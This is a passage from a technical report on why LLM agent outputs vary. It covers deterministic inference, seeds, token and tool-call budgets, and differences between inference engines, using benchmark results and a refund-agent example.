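This approach looks weaker when every request needs determinism, as in a benchmark run. Gond and colleagues found that LLM-42 still beat SGLang's deterministic mode on seven of eight workloads, but they tested only Llama-3.1-8B. Zhao and colleagues found it slower than batch-invariant kernels in their own test, and the share of drafted tokens it discarded rose from 18% on Qwen3-8B to 45% on Qwen3-30B-A3B. The latter is a mixture-of-experts model, like many of the largest open models, and sends each token through only some parts of its network. Zhao and colleagues suspect that a tiny numerical change can send a token to different parts.

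CoRun processes each prompt alone and then pads every batch to a constant size, so the ordinary fast kernels always add numbers in the same order. It was 15–324% faster than batch-invariant kernels, though it wastes computation when traffic is light. Its developers tested whether outputs repeated on 32 prompts per model, with at most 8 tokens per answer. That test is weak evidence of determinism because runs often agree for hundreds of tokens before they diverge, so the main support is the developers' proof.

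### What a seed controls

Setting a seed has no effect at temperature 0, though many developers do it expecting identical runs. A seed is the starting number for the generator that produces random draws, and at temperature 0 there are no draws.

At temperatures above zero, a seed can fix the random draws but not the token probabilities. One common sampling method lays the candidates' probabilities end to end between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose segment contains the draw. Suppose the refund option comes first, with a probability of 0.867, and escalation comes next. A draw of 0.8665 selects the refund, but if a different batch lowers the refund's probability to 0.866, the same draw selects escalation. Runs with the same seed can therefore diverge even when no two candidates are nearly tied, if a draw lands close to a boundary between segments.

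Repeatable sampling needs stable probabilities and a seed tied to each request, so that the random draws don't depend on other requests in the batch. SGLang's deterministic mode provides both, and LMSYS designed it to reproduce sampled output exactly at temperatures above 0. In LMSYS's batching tests, 50 trials in normal mode gave up to 18 different outputs, while all the trials in each deterministic-mode test gave the same output.

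Even then, the guarantee holds only for the same weights, hardware and software. Hydari and Iqbal note that some commercial API providers accept a seed but describe the resulting determinism as best effort, because their infrastructure may change. A seed also doesn't control what an agent's tools return.

### Sixty thousand coding attempts

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much these effects matter for agents. They ran three models in two scaffolds on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the software repair test from the previous section. They ran each combination ten times at temperature 0 and ten times at the model's recommended temperature, producing 60,000 trajectories with 1.88 million tool calls. The models were Qwen3-32B, a general open model; DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained further for coding agents; and Devstral-2,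 a larger coding model run through its developer Mistral's API. The table gives the mean percentage of tasks solved and the standard deviation between runs.

| Model and recommended temperature | Scaffold | At recommended temperature | At temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, 0.6 | nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, 0.6 | R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, 1.0 | nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
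| DeepSWE-preview, 1.0 | R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, 0.2 | nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2, 0.2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination, so a gain of two or three points between single runs may be noise.

Temperature 0 did not reduce this noise in any of the six pairs. The standard deviation at temperature 0 exceeded 1.5 points in three of them. The apparent increases may be chance, because ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym solved 22.3% of tasks at temperature 0, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points between runs. That is close to the 1.9 points expected if each of the 500 tasks independently had a 22.3% chance of success.

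At temperature 0, Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym solved 35% of tasks on an average attempt and about 60% at least once in five attempts, the largest gain from repeated attempts in the study. If its runs had been identical, the extra attempts would not have solved any more tasks. Temperature 0 lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points in one scaffold and 15 in the other, without making it more consistent.

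Runs typically split within the first 1% of the trajectory. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median position of the first difference was token 5 at temperature 1 and token 56 at temperature 0. In one case, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 had to add a method to Django, a web framework. They wrote the same 93 tokens of reasoning, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file, put its change in the wrong place and broke the program's syntax. The second searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

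In that case the runs diverged before the first tool call, so the environment can't have caused the split. That points to the serving system, but Bjarnason and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with batch-invariant kernels, so it is unknown how much of the later variation came from tools and timing. None of the three models is near the current frontier. The score of an agent that solves 95% of the tasks can vary less, with a standard deviation of at most about one percentage point by the same coin-flip calculation.

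### Whether determinism is worth having

The best argument for determinism is that it makes faults reproducible. If the refund agent pays the wrong customer, an engineer with the saved prompt and tool results can replay the run, change one thing and see whether the fault disappears. Without determinism, the fault may disappear by chance, so the engineer can't tell whether the change fixed it. Determinism can also help with training. In an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, reinforcement learning collapsed partway through when the software that generated text and the software that trained the model produced slightly different numerical results. Making the results match exactly prevented the collapse, but so did a standard statistical correction.

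An agent that gives the same output every time for one message may still decide differently when the message is reworded. If the model gives a refund and an escalation nearly equal probability, deterministic software will pick the same one every time a customer writes "arrived broken", but may pick the other when the next customer writes "came broken". A developer who sees 100 identical outputs for the same message could easily think the agent is more reliable than it is.

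*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) takes this objection much further. It argues that a language model defines a probability distribution over outputs, and that insisting on one output per prompt hides the model's uncertainty, its alternative lines of reasoning and its rare dangerous responses. It favours systems whose distribution of outputs stays stable and whose outputs agree in meaning. It accepts that exact repeatability is indispensable for debugging and regression tests, but opposes making it the norm for deployment and evaluation.

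If an agent does something harmful in 1% of sampled runs, a test at temperature 0 may never reveal it, while 100 independent samples have a 63% chance of showing it at least once.

Their experiments are less convincing. They gave 17 models four language-classification tasks and measured the ratio of accuracy on reworded questions to accuracy on the originals. For GPT-4o, the ratio was 0.75–0.84 with one greedy answer and 0.87–0.93 with a majority vote over ten answers sampled at temperature 0.7. Most of the other models showed a similar gap. However, this comparison changes both the temperature and the number of answers. The gap is also odd, because a majority vote on a one-word label should usually give the model's most likely label, as greedy decoding does. It would make more sense if the models wrote some reasoning before the label. Some of the reported figures are also inconsistent. For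 one Llama model, the stated range is 0.89–0.96, but two of the four values listed beside it are 0.80 and 0.86.

Joshi and colleagues make a good case for testing many samples, but that doesn't count against making those samples repeatable. Their experiments test greedy decoding rather than deterministic inference. With SGLang's per-request seeds, a developer can sample ten different answers, choose one by vote, and reproduce the same ten answers later. For safety tests, a developer can run the refund agent with 100 seeds and several wordings of each complaint, then replay any failure from its seed, provided the test also records what the tools returned.

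In production the benefit is smaller because few customers send exactly the same message twice, while every request runs slower. LMSYS recommends its deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility, which seems right for most agents at present. Checking only selected requests, as LLM-42 does, could reduce the slowdown enough to make determinism practical for a few high-stakes decisions, such as large refunds.

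## Limits on output, reasoning and total tokens

A token limit can change an agent's results far more than any temperature between 0 and 1. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B on the 1,319 problems of GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. With the same prompts and scoring rule, the model got 0.08% of the problems right with an output cap of 8 tokens and 93.18% with a cap of 1,024. A cap of 8 tokens is unrealistically low for an agent, but more realistic limits cause the same kind of failure. The symptoms depend on which limit the agent has reached.

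### What happens at each limit

| Limit | What it restricts | What happens when the agent reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Output cap | Tokens in one response, usually including reasoning | The response stops in mid-sentence or mid-call |
| Context window | Prompt and response together, in one call | The response stops early, or the scaffold has already discarded some history |
| Reasoning share | The part of the output that goes on reasoning | Little or nothing is left for the answer |
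| Task budget | Tokens or tool calls over the whole task | The scaffold stops the agent or makes it answer at once |

Suppose the refund agent reaches its output cap while it is writing a tool call. The payment code might receive this:

```
{"name": "issue_refund", "arguments": {"order_id": "A173", "amount": 4
```

If the token cap cuts off a tool call partway through the amount 40.00, a strict parser rejects the incomplete JSON. Code that repairs the JSON by adding the missing brackets would accept it, and the customer would get 4.00. Claude's API labels a response cut off this way with the stop reason "max_tokens". For an incomplete tool call, Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* advises sending the request again with a higher cap. For ordinary text, the code can instead ask the model to continue from where it stopped. Checking the stop reason is safer than counting tokens, because some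 providers stop a response before it reaches the requested cap.

The context window is usually much larger than the output cap. Claude Opus 5 has a window of 1 million tokens but can write at most 128,000 in one response. If the window fills up partway through a response, the API returns the stop reason "model_context_window_exceeded", and the code that handles the response has to treat it as truncated. Scaffolds such as Codex avoid this by replacing old messages with a shorter history, but that history may omit something the model needs. For example, if it omits a refund already paid for order A173, the agent may pay it again, and the stop reason will not indicate that anything was missing.

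A reasoning model's output cap usually covers both its reasoning and its answer. When Verma turned on Qwen3-8B's reasoning and set a cap of 256 tokens, the average response had 256 tokens of reasoning and no answer tokens. The model scored 8.4%, presumably because the scoring code sometimes found the right number in the unfinished reasoning. The API for Claude Opus 5 omits the text of the model's thinking by default, so a response that reaches the cap during thinking can contain no readable text, although Anthropic still charges for the thinking tokens.

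The scaffold normally enforces the task budget. Strands Agents, a framework for building agents, has separate stop reasons for reaching the output cap on one call, the total token limit, the turn limit and the context window limit. Separate reasons are useful because each limit has a different remedy. Raising the output cap, for example, does not help an agent that has run out of turns. A forced stop can leave a task half done, for example with a refund paid but the customer not told.

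Providers sometimes impose a limit of this kind too. When Claude uses tools that run on Anthropic's servers, such as web search, the server pauses after 10 iterations by default and returns the stop reason "pause_turn". The developer's code should send the response back so that Claude can continue. If the code treats the response as final, the answer will be incomplete.

A budget on total tokens runs out faster than an agent's output would suggest, because the scaffold resends the growing history with every call. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the fiftieth prompt is 100,000 tokens long, but the first 50 prompts add up to about 2.55 million. After 100 calls the total is about 10.1 million, so a budget of several million tokens would run out before then.

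### Accuracy under a cap

Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, give a simple formula for the effect of an output cap. Let F(b) be the share of responses that finish within b tokens, a_c the accuracy of those that finish, and a_t the accuracy of those that the cap truncates. Out of 1,000 responses, 1,000 × F(b) finish and a fraction a_c of these are right. The other 1,000 × (1 − F(b)) don't finish, and a fraction a_t of these are right anyway. Adding the two groups and dividing by 1,000 gives the overall accuracy:

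$$A(b) = F(b)\,a_c + (1 - F(b))\,a_t$$

With reasoning on and a cap of 512 tokens, Qwen3-8B scored 56.9% on GSM8K. Only 37.4% of its responses finished within the cap, and 99.0% of those were right. Of the truncated responses, 31.8% were marked right because the scoring code looked for a usable number in the unfinished text. With reasoning off, the same model scored 93.1% under the same cap and used an average of 152 tokens.

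An agent would usually do worse than this, because a truncated tool call is useless. If a_t is 0, accuracy drops to about 59% when 60% of responses finish, and to 37% when 37.4% finish.

The formula also gives the point at which reasoning becomes worthwhile. Setting A(b) equal to the accuracy without reasoning and solving for F(b) gives

$$F(b) = \frac{0.931 - 0.318}{0.990 - 0.318} \approx 0.91$$

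so about 91% of responses have to finish before reasoning catches up. In the experiment that took a cap of about 2,048 tokens, although the average response at that cap was only 744 tokens long. A developer who sets the cap a little above the average length will truncate many of the longer responses.

This calculation treats a_c and a_t as constants, but they vary. The responses that finish within 512 tokens are probably answers to easier problems, and a higher cap lets the model finish harder ones, which it gets wrong more often. The formula is true by definition, so it can always account for a score afterwards, but predicting a score requires new measurements. Small samples can be enough for this. Nie and colleagues predicted accuracy at various caps from random samples of 50 problems, with a typical error of about 3.5 percentage points.

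They also conclude that a tight cap lowers larger models' scores more, but their evidence for this is weaker. With reasoning on and a cap of 512 tokens, Qwen3-8B scored 56.9%, Qwen3.5-9B scored 15.5% and Qwen3.5-27B scored 18.4%. The big drop is between two models of almost the same size from different generations, and the 27B model did slightly better than the 9B. The figures do show that a newer model can reason at much greater length. Only 0.7% of the 27B model's responses finished within 512 tokens. Even with a cap of 4,096, it scored 87.5% with reasoning and 98.0% without.

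### Where a higher cap stops helping

Verma's tests show how abrupt the change can be. With reasoning off, Qwen3-8B did as follows on GSM8K:

| Output cap | Responses truncated | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 100% | 2.3% |
| 128 | 99.1% | 4.9% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.6% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.0% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.2% |

On a subset of 512 problems, raising the cap from 256 to 1,024 tokens corrected 197 wrong answers and made no right answers wrong. Raising it from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens changed the final answer to only seven of the 1,319 problems (0.53%). Of those seven answers, one went from right to wrong and none went from wrong to right.

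Quadrupling the cap from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens also lengthened the average response only from 290 tokens to 293, because a model normally stops when it has finished. Verma did not measure how long the longest responses became, which matters for models that get stuck in loops. Still, a cap that is too low does far more harm than one that is too high. Verma recommends raising the cap on a sample of tasks until almost no responses are truncated and the score has levelled off.

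The right cap depends on the prompt as well as the model. Nie and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B on GSM8K with reasoning off and a cap of 256 tokens, and the model scored 87.5%, compared with 51.6% in Verma's test. Its responses were about half as long as those in Verma's test when the cap was high enough for it to finish, so far fewer of them hit the 256-token cap. The two tests probably used different prompts, although their rules for extracting the answer may also have differed.

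Token caps can reverse a ranking of models. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) lists a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model at 62.4% on average over four mathematics benchmarks, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 54.4% and the trillion-parameter Kimi at 40.0%. But the Qwen model could write up to 8,192 tokens and used 6,132 on average. On AIME, a hard mathematics competition, Kimi averaged exactly 2,048 tokens and got nothing right, almost certainly because every response hit a cap of 2,048. The comparison is therefore very weak evidence of which model is better at mathematics.

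The same team trained the Qwen model to reason more briefly, which cut its average response from 6,132 tokens to 1,886 while its score fell only from 62.4% to 61.0%. An output cap can't shorten the reasoning this way, because it cuts the model off without changing how it reasons.

### Truncated reasoning compared with none

If a token limit would cut off a model's reasoning, an agent may do better by having the model answer without reasoning. *Broken Chains* (Su, Purushothaman et al., 2026) measured how many tokens four models used on AIME problems without a limit, then allowed them 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of that number. At the 50% limit, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 17% of the problems when it reasoned and 53% when told to answer directly. At the 30% limit, it solved 7% and 47%. Gemini 3 Flash solved 17% with reasoning and 67% without at the 10% limit.

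These percentages look like results from 30 problems, so 53% against 17% would be 16 problems against 5. That gap is too large to put down to chance, but the comparison is flawed because the runs with and without reasoning had different token limits. Each limit was a share of the tokens the model normally used in the same condition.

Su and colleagues suggest that unfinished reasoning misleads the model, for example by leaving it with a premise and no conclusion. A simpler explanation is that many of the truncated responses never reached an answer. Their experiment can't distinguish between the two, but a remedy that Nie and colleagues tested gives some support to the second. Qwen3-8B first tried each problem without reasoning. If it didn't finish, it tried again with reasoning up to a limit. If it completed its reasoning, they used its answer directly. Otherwise, they passed the unfinished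 reasoning to a second call that had its own token allowance for the answer. On 500 competition problems with up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning, this scored 74.0%, compared with 71.0% when reasoning and answer shared one cap and 68.4% with no reasoning and a cap of 2,048. The three-point gain over the shared cap is within the margin of error. But with a limit of 2,048 tokens, which truncated about 91% of the reasoning, the score was 12.2 points higher than for the same procedure without the second call. This suggests much of the unfinished reasoning was useful and lacked only an answer.

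Grok 4.1 was the exception in Su's tests. With reasoning, it still solved 83% of the problems when it had only 10% of its usual tokens. It may be better at reasoning briefly, or the limit may not have applied to its hidden reasoning. In Zeng's tests, a fast version of Grok 4.1 averaged 9,361 tokens on AIME, while no other hosted model averaged more than about 2,040. If the limit did not apply to hidden reasoning, the same cap would restrict Grok less than its competitors.

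### Budgets for a whole task

A limit on tool calls is much like an output cap. Dragic, Rio and Ifrah (2026) built an agent that answers questions about a fictional bicycle factory by searching its documents and database tables, described in *Schema-Agnostic Graph Reasoning Agent for Hybrid Knowledge Graphs*. They ran it with DeepSeek V4-Flash and allowed 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 tool calls per question. They told the agent its limit at the start and warned it after it had used about 80% of its calls. If it ran out, it had to answer with whatever it had found.

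On the larger of two question sets (258 questions), the agent ran out of calls 118 times with a budget of 10 and 11 times with a budget of 30. On the smaller set (148 questions), the same increase in budget reduced the number from 62 to 3. Accuracy rose steeply up to a budget of about 30 calls and then levelled off.

With 10 calls, the agent got 63.6% of the larger set right. If it was right about 90% of the time when it finished its search, Nie's formula implies that it was right about a third of the time when it had to stop early. As with output caps, average use is a poor guide to setting the limit. The agent averaged only about 13 turns per question when it had a generous budget, but a budget of 13 would have cut off many of the harder searches. The figure of 30 comes from one model and one invented factory, so other agents may need different budgets.

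The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested much larger budgets in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). It ran three generations of Claude Opus and three of GPT-5, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. All the agents used the same scaffold and had between 5 million and 30 million tokens per attempt, counting input, output and reasoning. Once the history passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced earlier turns with a summary.

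An agent could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt. In half of the attempts it learned whether each answer was right, and in the other half only that the system had saved the answer. Each model made five attempts at every task under both conditions. The table compares scores at the full budget with scores at budgets typical of published evaluations.

| Benchmark | Subject | Typical budget | Full budget | Average gain, in points |
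|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

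Evaluators already give coding agents generous token budgets, so the small gains on the two software benchmarks don't mean that these agents need few tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a later summary of this research, starts its comparison at 1 million tokens and reports that performance on these two benchmarks rises by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million. HealthBench scores, by contrast, levelled off within 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code, and help little when it gets weak or no feedback.

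By contrast, when AISI gave ten models up to 50 million tokens for each of 71 hacking challenges, all ten were still improving at the limit. About 8% of the tasks were solved only after 10 million tokens or more. On a simulated network attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens.

Some of the measured gains would not be available to an agent in ordinary use. The researchers counted an attempt as a success if any submitted answer was right, even if the agent later replaced it with a wrong one. When they counted only the first or the last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, agents that learned whether each answer was right gained 15.5 points, and those that didn't gained 8.3. A refund agent can't submit several decisions and keep the correct one, but a coding agent with a good set of tests works under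 conditions closer to the experiment's.

### Why newer models gain more

The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied between models by almost as much as the average gain, and newer models tended to benefit more. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, stopped improving earlier than their successors. The FrontierMath result is weak evidence alone because the test had only 12 problems, but the pattern also appears beyond that test.

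McFadyen and colleagues looked at individual tasks to find out why. On all six benchmarks in this analysis, newer models solved tasks that older ones could not, and on five they succeeded more consistently. Many of the newly solved tasks were hard, and hard tasks tend to need more tokens. On four of the six benchmarks, newer models also used fewer tokens on the tasks they could solve, which on its own would make a large budget matter less with each generation. However, AISI notes that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

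A low token budget can therefore hide progress. AISI estimates a model's time horizon for cybersecurity tasks, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes 80% of the time. For one recent model, the estimate rose from about 40 minutes with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. At the frontier, it rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. The trend over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget. A small budget cuts off the longest tasks first, and the newest models have improved most on those tasks.

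AISI roughly estimates that a task takes thousands of tokens if a person needs a minute to do it, millions if they need an hour and billions if they need a week. These round numbers rise faster than AISI's fitted trend, in which tokens increase at most in proportion to human time, so they are useful only as orders of magnitude.

Most of these results come from watching one long attempt and noting how much the agent had achieved after each million tokens. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, points out that an agent may perform differently if it is given a small budget and told so, just as a person plans a job differently with a day to do it than with a week. METR does not know how large this effect is for agents.

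Since Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic has let developers set a task budget of at least 20,000 tokens. The model receives a countdown as it works. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude uses the countdown to prioritise its work and finish tidily, but may be less thorough if the budget is too small. The budget is advisory, whereas the output cap is a hard limit that isn't shown to the model, so the model can't adjust its work as it nears the cap. An agent may need the budget to pace its work and the cap as a safeguard.

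### Why a number does not carry over to another model

The simplest reason is that models divide text into tokens differently. Claude Opus 4.7 introduced a new tokenizer, the component that divides the text, and later Opus models use it too. Anthropic says the same input can produce roughly 0 to 35% more tokens than before, depending on the type of content.

In the worst case, a cap of 1,000 tokens now holds only as much text as 740 tokens did before, so a response that used to fill 80% of the cap would no longer fit. A scaffold that summarises the history at 130,000 tokens would do so at the equivalent of about 96,000 old tokens, and the agent would start losing details sooner. Anthropic advises developers to raise both the cap and the summarising threshold. The total bill may still fall, because the model may need fewer tokens for the same work. In Anthropic's internal coding test, Opus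 4.7 used tokens more efficiently than its predecessor at every effort level, but the company recommends measuring this on real traffic.

How much a model reasons can matter more than its tokenizer. Opus 4.8 answers without thinking unless the developer turns thinking on, whereas Opus 5 thinks unless the developer turns it off. Suppose the refund agent runs on Opus 4.8 with a cap of 300 tokens, which is enough for a 200-token explanation and tool call. If the developer changes only the model's name, Opus 5 may use all 300 tokens for thinking and never issue the refund. AWS's *Adaptive thinking*, a guide to using Claude through Amazon's cloud, lists several models, including Claude Fable 5.1, on which developers can't turn thinking off.

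With Opus 4.6, developers could limit reasoning directly by setting a thinking budget of, say, 10,000 tokens. Opus 4.7 rejects a thinking budget with an error. Developers instead choose one of five levels of reasoning effort: low, medium, high, xhigh or max. For xhigh or max, Anthropic suggests starting with an output cap of 64,000 tokens.

The same effort level can mean different things on different models, and it does not specify a number of tokens. Anthropic changed how many tokens each level uses between Opus 4.7 and Opus 5, and it recommends retesting the levels after changing models. It also lists different defaults, "high" for Opus 5 and "medium" for Claude Haiku 5.5. The names are even less comparable across companies. When McFadyen and colleagues wanted high effort from every model, they chose "xhigh" for Claude and "high" for GPT.

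Besides shortening the reasoning, lower effort makes Opus 4.7 call far fewer tools when it searches or writes code, and keep strictly to what the prompt asks for. If a developer lowers the effort to save money, the refund agent may stop looking up the order before it decides. On Opus 5, lower effort doesn't reliably shorten the visible answer, so a long message may still hit the output cap. Anthropic recommends asking for a shorter answer in the prompt.

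As with temperature, an intermediary can hide the change. OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many providers, accepts a numeric reasoning budget for Opus 4.7 but ignores it, so the model can reason for much longer than the developer intended.

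## The same weights on different inference engines

A team that runs an open model on its own machines must choose an inference engine itself instead of leaving that to a provider. The engine builds the prompt, applies default settings, does the model's arithmetic and looks for tool calls in the output. Engines differ in all of these steps, even when they load the same weights. The largest failures tend to come from prompt formats, parsers and default settings, all of which a team can correct. Differences in arithmetic change many individual answers but seldom consistently raise or lower the average score.

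### Five engines against a reference

In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) compared five engines with a reference, Hugging Face's Transformers library. The engines were vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama, a popular program for running models on personal computers. They ran five open models, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, on four benchmarks: GSM8K (school mathematics), GPQA Diamond (hard science questions), SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming).

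To isolate the engine's effect, the researchers used the same 16-bit weights, the same GPU and greedy decoding throughout. They applied each chat template themselves and sent one request at a time, so batching did not affect the scores. The table shows the gap between the highest and lowest of the six scores, in percentage points.

| Model | GSM8K | GPQA | SimpleQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
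| Qwen3 4B | 0.4 | 4.1 | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.2 | 3.5 | 0.8 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.1 | 5.3 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 16.6 | 8.6 | 1.0 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 Thinking 30B | 0.4 | 3.5 | 1.4 | 5.7 |

Six of the 20 gaps are below one point. The largest is for DeepSeek's small reasoning model on GSM8K, and it comes from just two engines. The model scored 78.5% with Transformers and within 0.3 points of that with llama.cpp, SGLang and vLLM, but 73.5% with LMDeploy and 61.9% with Ollama.

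The ranking of the models was also fairly stable. In 19 of 20 combinations of engine and benchmark, the five models came in the same order as with Transformers. However, most of the models' scores were far apart, so small differences between engines were unlikely to change the order. The exception was a closely matched pair on GPQA, where Qwen3 4B beat DeepSeek's model by 2.5 points with Transformers and lost to it by 0.5 with LMDeploy.

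Individual answers changed more than the scores. The DeepSeek model's answers differed between Ollama and Transformers on 27.37% of the 1,319 GSM8K questions. On GPQA, its responses were on average over 9,000 tokens shorter with Ollama. In a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, the success rate against the DeepSeek model varied by 8.9 points between engines, while Llama 3.1 8B resisted consistently. The gaps on GSM8K stayed almost the same when the researchers raised the temperature to 0.7.

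### Defaults that a team can correct

Pape and colleagues traced the largest gaps to two defaults. The first adds an extra beginning-of-sequence token, which marks the start of the text. The researchers sent finished prompts, but Ollama still put this token in front, presumably duplicating one from the template. LMDeploy did the same for DeepSeek's model, and removing the extra token raised that model's GSM8K score from 73.5% to 78.2%, almost level with Transformers.

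The second is Ollama's repetition penalty of 1.1, which makes the model less likely to reuse tokens. The usual method divides a token's logit by the penalty if the token has appeared recently and its logit is positive. Suppose the refund agent has mentioned order A173 in its explanation and now has to copy the number into the tool call. If the right token has a logit of 20 and a wrong one that hasn't appeared recently has 19, the penalty lowers the right one to 18.2, and greedy decoding picks the wrong one. The penalty can cause such errors in tool calls and mathematical reasoning because both have to repeat names and numbers exactly. Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't prevent this, because the engine applies the penalty before it picks the largest logit.

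The researchers corrected each default separately on GSM8K:

| Setting | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ollama, as installed | 74.3% | 61.9% |
| Ollama, extra token removed | 82.6% | 69.2% |
| Ollama, penalty off | 76.0% | 73.5% |
| Transformers | 84.2% | 78.5% |

For Llama, the two gains add up to 10.0 points, almost exactly the 9.9-point gap to Transformers. For DeepSeek's model, they add up to more than the gap, so they must overlap. Neither default lowered Qwen3 4B's score. Its template uses no beginning-of-sequence token, and turning off the penalty made no difference.

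These results apply to Ollama 0.13.5, and later versions may have different defaults. But settings also cause trouble on other engines. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, says in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* that wrong sampling settings caused a significant portion of the odd benchmark scores users reported.

### Differences in arithmetic

Correcting the defaults does not make engines produce the same results, because they still add numbers in different orders and at different precision. Prefix caching is one cause of these differences. The engine stores its intermediate results for the start of the prompt and computes only the new part. This saves an agent a lot of computation, but it splits the calculation into different pieces, which changes the rounding. Four of the five engines use prefix caching by default. When Pape and colleagues turned it off, the GPQA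 score of DeepSeek's model rose by 3.5 points on Ollama and fell by 0.5 on llama.cpp.

At 16-bit precision, two tokens can have the same logit. PyTorch, which Transformers runs on, then picks the token with the lower number in the vocabulary, while LMDeploy picks whichever one its parallel search returns. Changing LMDeploy to follow PyTorch's rule, the reference behaviour, lowered the GPQA score of DeepSeek's model by 3.5 points.

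A shift of 3.5 points on GPQA is seven questions out of 198. Suppose a change in rounding switches 40 answers between right and wrong, with each direction equally likely. The net change would typically be about √40, or six questions. So we would expect shifts of this size if rounding just reshuffles the answers a model is unsure about. On GSM8K, which has nearly seven times as many questions, none of the numerical changes moved a score by more than 1.1 points. Pape and colleagues also found no numerical optimisation that consistently raised or lowered scores.

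Such differences can also change the steps an agent takes. *Measuring the Task Value of Precision Upgrades in Closed-Loop Agents* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Patodiya in which prefix caching changed 36.2% of tool-using trajectories with 16-bit weights and 75.0% with 4-bit weights. A changed trajectory may still end in success, so these figures are weak evidence about reliability.

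Running everything on Transformers would avoid these differences, but it would be much slower. In Pape's speed test, Qwen3 30B produced 12 tokens per second on Transformers and 137 on SGLang. Transformers had the best average rank for accuracy, but it was the sole leader in only 7 of 20 comparisons, and the data don't establish that it is more accurate than any of the other engines.

Papers often report scores without naming the inference engine. Pape and colleagues used a language model to search papers from five leading conferences for ones that ran open models locally. Of the 2,257 such papers that provided no code, only 36% named the engine.

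### Kimi K2 on vLLM

Pape and colleagues built the prompts themselves and tested no tool calls, so their scores don't reflect how an engine applies the chat template or parses tool calls, and agents depend on both. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer's account of getting Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 to work on vLLM, shows how badly these steps can fail. The engineer ran Moonshot AI's test of 4,000 requests. The official API had made 1,286 valid tool calls, and its "Turbo" version had made 1,301, with no invalid ones. The same model on vLLM 0.11.0 made 218. Most of the other responses ended with the finish reason "stop".

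To find the cause, the engineer built the prompts outside vLLM with the model's own template and sent them to a lower-level interface that takes finished text. Most of the failures disappeared, so the weights were fine and the problem was in how vLLM applied the template. The engineer found two faults in the prompt and one in the parser. The table describes the special markers in words.

| Fault | What vLLM used or received | What it should have been |
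|---|---|---|
| Missing generation prompt | The prompt ends after the user's message | The prompt ends with markers that open the assistant's reply |
| Empty content shown as a list | An earlier assistant message opens with `[{'type': 'text', 'text': ''}]`, followed by its tool calls | The message opens directly with its tool calls |
| Tool-call ID in the wrong format | `search:2` | `functions.search:2` |

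The first fault did the most damage. Kimi's template adds the markers that open a reply only if the engine passes it a parameter called `add_generation_prompt`. For security, vLLM passes only the parameters that a template function declares by name. Kimi's function accepted this one through a catch-all for extra parameters, so vLLM dropped it without an error message. Without the markers, the model tended to continue the conversation as plain text.

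The second fault affected conversations with earlier tool calls. An assistant message that contains only a tool call has empty text. vLLM converted that empty text into a list with one empty item, because it stores all messages in a common format. Kimi's template was written to handle text, so it inserted the list into the prompt, including the brackets. The refund agent's prompt would have contained these stray characters before its own earlier calls.

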